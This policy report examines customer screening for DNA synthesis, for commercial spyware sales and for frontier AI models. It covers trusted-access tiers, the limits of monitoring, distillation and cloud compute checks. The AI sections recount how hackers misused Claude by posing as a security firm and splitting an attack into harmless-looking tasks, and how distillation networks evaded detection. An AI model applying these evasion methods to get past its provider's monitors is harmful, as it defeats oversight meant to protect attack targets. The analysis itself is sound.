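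The third test is the hardest to judge. No publicly known attack has used made-to-order DNA, but very few people have had both the skill and the wish to carry one out, so screening may have done little to prevent one. Screening also does little against governments. American intelligence agencies have reported biological weapons threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea every year since 2022, and a state can make its own DNA or order a domestic company to do it. Screening is meant for individuals and small groups, who depend much more on commercial suppliers.

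Gronvall notes that people can avoid screening by altering existing DNA instead of ordering a new sequence, and that some pathogens can be found in nature. She supports screening as one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

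## Screening government buyers of hacking tools

Companies that sell phone-hacking tools usually know who their customers are, because most say they sell only to governments. They need to know what a government will do with the product, and checking the buyer's identity reveals little about that. Identity checks are more useful to DNA suppliers, which look for the rare customer who lies about who they are.

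### How the market formed

Police forces began to want the intelligence services' hacking tools when encryption spread to ordinary phones and made wiretaps less useful. Private companies offered such tools to governments that could not develop their own.

Hacking Team, founded in Milan in 2003, was one of the first companies to sell hacking tools to governments. Its product was *spyware*, software that secretly copies what is on a device and can turn on its microphone. NSO Group, which sells Pegasus, followed in 2010. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli military intelligence officer, founded Intellexa, which sells Predator. A former commander of Israel's Unit 8200 and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak helped found Paragon, which makes Graphite.

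Spyware companies sell a complete service, including the means of infection, the control system, training and updates. A *flaw broker* sells only knowledge of software weaknesses that the software's maker has not yet found. Brokers buy this information from researchers and resell it to spyware companies or governments. In 2019 one broker, Zerodium, advertised up to $2.5 million for a way into Android phones. A spyware company can cut off an abusive customer by withholding updates, but a broker has no such control after a sale. In 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor's hacking division, pleaded guilty to selling stolen secrets to a Russian broker. AI models that find software flaws may increase the supply available to brokers.

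Feldstein and Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or phone-forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. Forty-four were autocracies, and 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. Google said in 2024 that it was tracking about 40 vendors. Of the 72 previously unknown flaws that attackers had used against its products since 2014, it attributed 35 to these vendors.

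*What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware and similar tools. Carnegie's count of 74 three years earlier covered known purchases, while the British figure covers access of any kind, so the two don't prove that the number rose. But neither figure suggests that controls have kept the market small.

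### An export rule that caught the defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export control group that had earlier limited encryption exports, added hacking tools to its control list in December 2013. Each member still issues its own licences, and none can veto another's sale.

The negotiators wanted to control companies like Hacking Team without making it illegal to send a virus sample to an antivirus laboratory. They defined *intrusion software* as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections to extract data or change how programs run. They required licences for the systems that create, deliver or operate this software and for the technology for developing it, but not for the software itself.

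The word "technology" caused much of the trouble. After the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015, security researchers pointed out that explaining a flaw often means explaining how to exploit it. A researcher in Texas might need a licence to warn a software company in Germany about a flaw, and discussing it with a foreign colleague in the next office could count as a deemed export. Companies that test their clients' defences also use software that resembles the controlled products. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

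The Commerce Department abandoned the draft, and American negotiators asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted information shared to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

Meanwhile, European governments were licensing spyware under the 2013 text. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, which showed sales to agencies in countries including Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy had given the company a general licence covering dozens of countries, and revoked it in 2016, after the leak.

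### Licences as diplomacy

Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but uses its export control lists. Under a 2007 law, a company needs the Defence Ministry's permission to market a controlled product abroad and again to export it. The ministry therefore knows about every lawful sale of Pegasus from Israel.

An exporting government can also approve a sale for reasons unrelated to how the buyer treats its critics. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Israeli governments had used Pegasus licences to win diplomatic support from countries such as Mexico and Panama, and to improve relations with Gulf states. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister for most of that period, denied offering spyware in exchange for favours. The newspaper also reported that NSO cut off Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and later restored the service with the Israeli government's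 encouragement.

Israel's defense ministry does refuse some spyware sales. According to press reports, Israel kept NSO's Pegasus from Ukraine and stopped Estonia from using it against Russian phones, to avoid angering Moscow. Licensing worked in that NSO obeyed, but it protected Israel's relations with Russia rather than the people a customer might spy on.

Foreign pressure can change which countries Israel's defense ministry allows as buyers. In November 2021, about three weeks after the United States blacklisted NSO, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the list of countries eligible to buy hacking tools from 102 to 37. Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those it removed.

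A company can also move to another country. Dilian ran his business from Cyprus until a police investigation there, then moved to Greece. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Later that year, the Atlantic Council, which published the study, mapped 49 spyware vendors and hundreds of connected companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries. When one firm closes or changes its name, its staff and investors often reappear in another.

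### What a supplier can see

NSO adopted a human rights policy in 2019. The company says it reviews a country's record and the agency that wants to buy, limits by contract how its tools are used, and investigates complaints. In 2021 it said these reviews had led it to turn down more than $300 million in sales. Outsiders can't verify this figure or learn which buyers the company refused.

Suppose an interior ministry buys spyware to find kidnappers. The supplier checks the country's courts, meets the police unit and makes the minister sign a promise to target only serious criminals. Two years later, a new minister tells the same unit to investigate an opposition mayor for "terrorism". The supplier's findings may have been correct at the time, and the order may even comply with local law. Only someone who can see the target's name and knows who the mayor is would notice the problem.

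Evidence from Poland contradicts NSO's long-standing claim that it can't see the data its customers collect. Prosecutors there allege that the previous government used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. In October 2026 they said that NSO had kept exclusive control of the server module for infecting phones, and that the Polish agency running the operation lacked passwords to many administrator accounts. Investigators also said they had found evidence that the company sent victims' data to Israel, according to *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026).

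On 2 December Prime Minister Donald Tusk said NSO had "full access" to the data (Smalley, 2026, *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware*). Tusk has a strong interest in the case because the targets included his wife, his daughter and his lawyer, and the accused officials belonged to a rival party. The prosecutors' technical finding is more useful than his summary, because a company that alone controls the infection server can probably learn which phones a customer attacks, even if its staff never read the stolen messages.

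WhatsApp argued in its lawsuit against NSO that customers only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps. In December 2025 Amnesty International published leaked material showing that Intellexa's staff could remotely access systems at some customers' premises. Some suppliers could therefore monitor customers' use of their tools much more closely than they have admitted.

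Customers have good reason to object to disclosing their targets, because a list can reveal a country's most sensitive investigations to a foreign company and perhaps to that company's government. This problem arose in Italy after WhatsApp found in early 2025 that someone had used Paragon's Graphite spyware to target about 90 WhatsApp users, including journalists and activists. Paragon told the newspaper *Haaretz* that it had offered to help determine whether the Italian services had used Graphite against a journalist. The services declined and Paragon ended the contract, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). Paragon did what its policy required, but only after outsiders had discovered the hacking.

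### American pressure on foreign vendors

The United States can't license an Israeli or Greek company's sales to a third country. Between 2021 and 2024 it instead restricted what vendors could get from America:

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Entity List (NSO and Candiru in 2021, Intellexa in 2023) | Requires a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a listed company |
| Executive Order 14093 (2023) | Forbids federal agencies to use spyware that poses certain security or misuse risks |
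| Visa bans (2024) | Let the State Department refuse entry to people involved in misusing spyware, and to their close relatives |
| Treasury sanctions (Intellexa, 2024) | Freeze assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with those named |

Commerce applies a "presumption of denial" to NSO and Candiru, meaning that it expects to refuse any application for a licence to export to them (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021). The listing made banks, investors and suppliers wary of NSO, which was already deep in debt, though it doesn't forbid the company to sell Pegasus. NSO laid off about 100 people in 2022. Its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, stepped down and went into other cybersecurity ventures with old NSO colleagues (Gee, *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, 2024).

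A listing has traditionally covered only the company it names, which helps vendors with many subsidiaries. In September 2025, Commerce extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. The ownership rule covers every industry, and officials did not write it with spyware in mind.

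The sanctions on Intellexa were the first the United States had imposed over alleged misuse of spyware, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware* (2025). On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the seven people it had targeted. It called this part of a "normal administrative process", The Hacker News (2025) reported, and an official said the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa.

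Earlier that month, Google had reported that Intellexa was evading the restrictions and still selling. Five Democratic senators complained in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the Treasury had acted without answering a bipartisan request for a briefing. In February 2026, a Greek court convicted one of the three over the use of Predator in Greece.

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to involve more countries, along with companies and civil society groups. Its 2025 code of practice asks governments to set legal limits on their own use of hacking tools, put that use under independent supervision, consider human rights in export licensing and avoid irresponsible vendors. More than twenty countries endorsed the code. Unlike Wassenaar, it covers buyers as well as sellers, but it is voluntary and Israel did not sign it.

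### The American government as a customer

The 2023 order was meant to use American purchasing power, so that a company that sold to abusive governments would risk losing a very large potential customer. But the order doesn't ban all commercial spyware. In a letter to the Department of Homeland Security, Lee, Brown and Ansari (2025) quote the order's main tests, which include "significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or foreign person". An agency can therefore buy a product if its leaders certify that the risks are acceptable.

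Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration stopped work the next month to check whether the contract complied with the order. The Trump administration reactivated the contract in August 2025, and procurement records show it closed on 20 January 2026. The department now says ICE has no relationship with Paragon or its new owner. It would not tell reporters whether agents can still use Paragon's tools through someone else.

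ICE uses some kind of commercial spyware. Its acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress in an April 2026 letter that he had approved a tool for investigating fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist groups, but he didn't name it. ICE (2026) asserted in the same letter that the department complied with the order. According to CyberScoop, certification requires an official to decide that the tool poses no serious counterintelligence risk or risk of foreign misuse. The public can't see the reasoning behind that decision. Senator Gary Peters wrote in a letter released by the Senate homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2026) that ICE had given his staff no substantive answer since they first asked in December 2025.

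*ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) reports that ICE has also set aside $96 million over five years for equipment from the Israeli company Cellebrite. The equipment extracts data from phones already in agents' possession, so it is not remote spyware.

American investors have also been buying spyware companies. AE Industrial Partners, a private equity firm, bought Paragon in late 2024 and merged it with an American cybersecurity company. NSO said in autumn 2025 that American investors had acquired it, and chose David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that the status of the acquisition was unclear.

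American ownership could give the US government more direct authority over these companies than the Entity List does, but it could also give the companies more influence in Washington. NSO has spent almost $8 million lobbying the US government since 2020, and its main aim is thought to be removal from the list. It was still blacklisted in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

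### WhatsApp in court

In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO for using its service to attack about 1,400 users. NSO claimed that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for. American courts rejected this argument, which would have protected most of the industry from lawsuits.

Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled against NSO in December 2024. The following May, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 for its losses and $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton considered the punitive award excessive and cut it to $4 million, nine times the losses, but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. The total of $4.4 million is about $3,200 per targeted user and little more than twice the value of ICE's contract with Paragon, so the order mattered more than the money. NSO has appealed the order.

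In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the order. An investigator at its parent company, Meta, had found 23 new accounts with features that the company associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not reveal exactly how he had identified them, because spyware companies could use the details to avoid detection. Hamilton denied the request in October, saying WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

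Apple dropped its case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. A judge could ease this problem by letting only the court and selected outside experts see the evidence, although NSO would still need a fair chance to challenge it.

Individual victims have a harder time in court. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO in California after Pegasus attacks on their phones. A court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the lower court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute represents the journalists and plans to appeal.

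### Lawsuits and lost customers against licences

A lawsuit can proceed even if a government supports the sale. WhatsApp could sue NSO over attacks by customers whom the Israeli Defence Ministry had approved, and the case forced NSO to disclose documents that no licensing office had published. But WhatsApp took almost six years to get an injunction, and enforcing one requires evidence that plaintiffs may be unwilling to reveal. A ministry that is willing to act can stop a sale before anyone gets hurt.

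Lost business seems to have hurt NSO more than either. The blacklisting frightened its investors, was followed by tighter Israeli licensing, and did enough damage that NSO spent years trying to reverse it. Debt and bad publicity also contributed to the company's troubles. The threat of blacklisting is much weaker against a company with no hope of American customers. Intellexa kept selling under sanctions. If vendors come to expect Washington to lift restrictions and buy their products anyway, even those that want American business will have less reason to refuse a bad customer.

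### Rules without much denial

Most of these controls are still in force, including Wassenaar's list, Israeli licensing, NSO's blacklisting and the 2023 order. The sanctions on Intellexa have weakened. Compliance varies with the company's situation. NSO apparently respects Israeli licensing decisions, while Intellexa spread its business across countries and kept operating. Outsiders cannot tell how well American agencies follow the 2023 order because the agencies keep their certifications secret.

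The third test needs care because the controls are supposed to keep spyware from abusive users without denying it to police who investigate murders. By that standard, they have mostly failed. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, first found Pegasus in 2016 in an attack on Ahmed Mansoor, a pro-democracy activist in the United Arab Emirates. Ten years later, it found that a Serbian student activist's phone had been infected with Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026, before local elections in March. Starks (2026) reports in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that investigators could not establish who had used it. NSO maintains that it stops any abuse it discovers.

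The Serbian case was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab confirmed, but that doesn't mean such attacks have become rare, because researchers can examine only the phones people bring them. The Serbian victims knew to ask because Apple had warned them. Two other phones in the same investigation contained a different program, NoviSpy. Amnesty International believes the Serbian authorities install it while they are holding the phone's owner, so a government that loses access to Pegasus can still spy on people it can arrest.

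## Customer screening by AI companies

A spyware company can investigate a government buyer thoroughly and still not know whose phone the buyer will attack. An AI company that keeps its models on its own computers can monitor its customers more closely, because every request passes through its systems. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI combined identity checks with such monitoring to decide who gets access to their models' riskiest abilities, mainly in hacking and biology.

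### From an invitation list to an application form

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike among the partners.

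Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an attack on any of these organizations' software could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Automated monitors looked for misuse but did not block partners' requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, an outside summary of the model's technical documentation.

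Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers to need AI cybersecurity tools eventually, far too many to invite one by one. In August it announced, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, that it would expand a scheme that accepts applications. *Cyber Verification Program* describes the version in force since October, which has three tiers.

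| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| What it allows | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Main checks | Identity, type of work, account security | Also staff background checks and evidence of testing experience | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
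| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Companies give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But applicants only have to attest that they have the required security controls.

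Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos and Fable still share one underlying model in version 5.2, so approval gives a customer fewer safeguards but not necessarily a different model. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference in every tier. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and those clients cannot send requests to the model themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

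### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, works similarly. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the steps for a company:

1. The company fills in a form about itself and its security work.
2. Persona, an identity verification firm, checks that the business is genuine.
3. OpenAI decides whether the company is eligible, and for which tier.
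4. The company's administrator switches on access for particular staff or projects.

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks. Red includes models that specialize in security, but the strongest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says Blue doesn't relax the safeguards on its newest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so an independent researcher who passes every check gets no extra help from that model.

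Under the contract, customers must police their own staff, report suspected misuse immediately, and pay OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Government customers on a separate track must also agree not to use the models for offensive operations, which products like Pegasus are built for.

### Access for biologists

Biology is harder to screen because beneficial work often resembles preparation for an attack. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why the company launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked.

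Fable's requests and answers are checked by a *classifier*, a smaller AI system. When it flags a biology question, a less capable model answers in Fable's place. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. The change mainly helped people with questions about health or schoolwork. Fable continued to block work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still could not use it for much of their research.

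Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists access to Mythos. Anthropic says in *Expanding support for scientists* that it developed this access with the US government. OpenAI has a biology programme for organizations and a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for the most advanced work. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant must show that the research fits its institutional mission, confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction" for some honest researchers.

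A scientist who passes these checks still faces the DNA supplier's screening when ordering a gene. This gives a second chance to stop a biological attack, and hacking has no equivalent step.

### What hosted access adds

A company that hosts an AI model can decide whether to answer each request. It can also review stored conversations, have staff examine the suspicious ones, and close an account within minutes. DNA suppliers and brokers of software flaws, by contrast, can't take back what they have sold.

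In September 2025, Anthropic discovered through monitoring that hackers were using Claude to attack about thirty organizations. It believed the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers had pretended to work for a security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Over about ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and warned the affected organizations. The hackers had already broken into a few of their targets, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it.

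Even with a full record of requests, an AI company may be unable to tell whether a customer has permission to attack a system. A power company testing its own network and a criminal who has broken into it can make identical requests. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but the company largely has to take their word.

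Monitoring also exposes customers' secrets. A bank's requests may describe security holes it has not yet fixed, which would make the AI company's records valuable to a thief. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default but exempts some customers for now. It is developing a system that would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. The exemptions protect confidential work but leave less evidence if something goes wrong.

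### How many honest users get flagged

Very few users intend serious harm, so even an accurate detector mostly flags honest people. Suppose a model has a million users and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people, want to misuse it. The detector catches 95 percent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Staff who review the flagged users correctly clear 98 percent of the honest ones but mistakenly clear 20 percent of the malicious ones, which leaves about 200 honest users and 76 malicious users still flagged.

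| | Honest users | Malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 999,900 | 100 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9,999 | 95 |
| Still blocked after review | 200 | 76 |

The share of flagged users who are malicious is 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9 percent. If the company banned everyone flagged, it would ban roughly 105 honest users for each malicious one. Reviewing flagged users before banning them lowers that ratio to below three to one, but at 20 minutes per user the review takes nearly 3,400 hours, and 24 malicious users are still not banned. The real result would probably be worse, because attackers learn what sets off the detector and change their behaviour.

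A company can tolerate more false alarms if it reroutes a question instead of banning the user. According to early Anthropic figures reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, Fable's classifiers rerouted questions in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. At 5 percent, this would happen in 50,000 of every million sessions, nearly all of them presumably with honest users. Most of these users would lose little, but a security researcher might be unable to use the model for an entire project.

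The calculation also helps explain why the companies have separate programmes for professionals. If 10,000 people pass the identity checks, a detector with the same 1 percent error rate flags only about 100 of them, and staff can examine each case properly. The company can also safely ignore many requests that would look suspicious from a stranger. However, a malicious person who gets approved has much more powerful tools.

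### Stolen accounts and resellers

An identity check does not stop someone else from taking over the account later. Since October 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to sign in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the key protects the account after a government ID check has linked it to a real person. The key does not stop an approved user from lending the account to someone else.

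A breach can also come from the supplier's side. In April 2026, an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview, partly through a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. According to Fortune (2026), the group had been using the model since its release, but reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic's careful choice of partners did not keep the group out, because the group never applied for access.

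Resellers are a larger problem. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but intermediaries open accounts elsewhere and resell access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed different customers' requests to avoid detection, and replaced accounts when Anthropic closed them.

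Other sales to Chinese groups are legal. OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). All three parents are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. OpenAI bars access from inside China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its services from approved countries. It may therefore accept a customer that Anthropic would reject for its Chinese ownership.

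Thorough checks on a small group of users can make restrictions based on nationality much easier to enforce. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign use of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not sort its public users by nationality, but some Glasswing partners kept access to Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

### Copying a model through its answers

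Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, gets around customer screening without anyone stealing the original model's weights. The new model may lack the original's safeguards, and if its developer publishes its weights, nobody can screen its users.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Just Security reports that OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a congressional committee.

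Anthropic later told two senators that people connected with Alibaba had used some 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily make. The requests can look ordinary too. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Checking customers individually would miss this, so the company looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repeated wording across accounts.

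Anthropic spotted MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Spotting the campaign before the release let Anthropic watch the copying in unusual detail, but by then MiniMax had collected millions of Claude's answers.

The reported numbers have grown quickly. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) cites Anthropic's September threat report, which counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, including 151 million that the company attributed to Alibaba between May and July. Better detection may account for some of the increase. Also in September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the accusations, naming six Chinese companies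 and calling distillation the core of their development strategy.

The benefit of the copying is harder to judge. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them, and Chinese companies have skilled researchers of their own. Anthropic argues that much of these companies' recent progress depends on American models, but it competes with them and supports the chip controls that their progress seems to undermine. Still, the campaigns show that a company can get millions of answers from a supplier that refuses to sell to it.

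### Checks by companies that rent out computers

Developers that train their own models don't need an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, but many rent computing power from a cloud company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

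The Biden administration left office a year later without finishing the rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for requiring companies to report AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order, which he had signed in January 2021. The chip rule of November 2026 gives cloud companies a strong reason to find out where large customers are headquartered, but it does not require general identity checks.

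Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the main scholarly case for such checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed checking only customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Cloud companies already measure usage for billing and can cut off a customer at any time, whereas they have no control over a chip once it is exported. The government would get early warning of a dangerous project, and could restrict particular customers instead of banning chip sales to whole countries.

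This plan largely avoids false alarms because very few customers rent that much computing power. The 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer, including someone renting a single server for a website. But a cloud company can more easily see how much computing power a customer uses than what the customer uses it for. A customer could also divide the work among several providers or rent from a foreign one that doesn't check. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to change over time, which would be essential because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability.

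### Who decides whom to trust?

Security companies compete partly on how quickly they find flaws, so access to the best models can determine which companies succeed. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By restricting access, AI companies can also earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

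Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it sells a security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. A rival that wants to build a product on Mythos needs Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers send requests to the model. Anthropic has a good safety reason for this restriction, but the restriction also protects Claude Security from competition.

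American officials influence some of the decisions too. A Brazilian bank that wanted Specialized Access to test its payment systems would have to pass a review that the US government takes part in. Officials may know about threats that Anthropic doesn't, but they could also favour companies from friendly countries, as Israel did with spyware licences.

The companies can reply that somebody has to choose, because opening these abilities to everyone would give them to criminals too. They have also become less exclusive. Anthropic first selected its own partners but now publishes its requirements, and an individual without a well-known employer can apply for the lowest tier. The advantage may not last long, since Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

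These are good reasons for some form of restricted access, but they don't show that individual decisions are fair. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher describes getting into Anthropic's programme immediately but being turned down by OpenAI, even though Persona had verified their identity. Support staff said they had no way to take the case further. One complaint doesn't prove that the system is arbitrary, and the researcher suspected a software fault. But applicants rejected by Anthropic also have no recourse except to reapply to the company after seven days. Both companies could publish how many applicants they refuse and let an independent reviewer hear appeals, without telling attackers how to pass the checks.

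## Industry bodies that police their members

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves which customers to trust, so either could win business by being less strict. An industry body can reduce this temptation by setting one standard for competing companies and checking that they meet it. American nuclear utilities have run such a body since 1979. The chemical industry tried something similar ten years later, with much weaker results.

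### What a company gains by cheating

Suppose ten companies run dangerous plants. A safety programme costs each company $20 million a year and cuts its annual chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An accident would cost the company responsible $1 billion. It would also cost each of the other nine $500 million in lost business and stricter regulation.

A company acting alone loses money on the programme, because it spends $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million (1 percent of $1 billion). But each company that runs the programme saves the industry as a whole $55 million (1 percent of $5.5 billion). All ten companies are better off if everyone takes part, yet any one of them gains $10 million a year by quietly skipping the work.

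A penalty of more than $10 million deters cheating, provided someone can detect it. If the companies also compete for customers, and a company that cheats can earn an extra $30 million by charging less, the penalty has to exceed $40 million.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a disagreement among scholars about whether formal penalties are essential. Many economists expect a body without penalties to attract companies that want to hide a poor record, and expect its members to promise more than they deliver. Others think embarrassment in front of peers, new professional norms and shared know-how can be enough.

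### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes melted part of the fuel at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Utilities that had nothing to do with the accident faced new rules and public opposition. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly twenty people, many on loan from other utilities, to spend two weeks at each plant. They watch operators at work, examine maintenance and interview staff. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best score, to 5. Between visits it monitors data from the plants, and if it finds a large enough gap in performance, it tells the plant in writing what to improve, an INPO executive explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).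 *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh calling this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the utilities' chief executives, who must attend a meeting about them. The head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives whose business that plant endangers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, as saying he always knew what was going on at his company's one nuclear station but was less sure about some of its coal units.

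A bad rating also costs a utility money, because the mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership. A utility could in theory leave INPO, but the commentator Jack Devanney thinks it would then find insurance nearly impossible to get. He also credits the shared accident payments under the Price-Anderson Act. Those payments dated from 1975, though, and the utilities founded INPO only after an accident had shown them how much they could owe.

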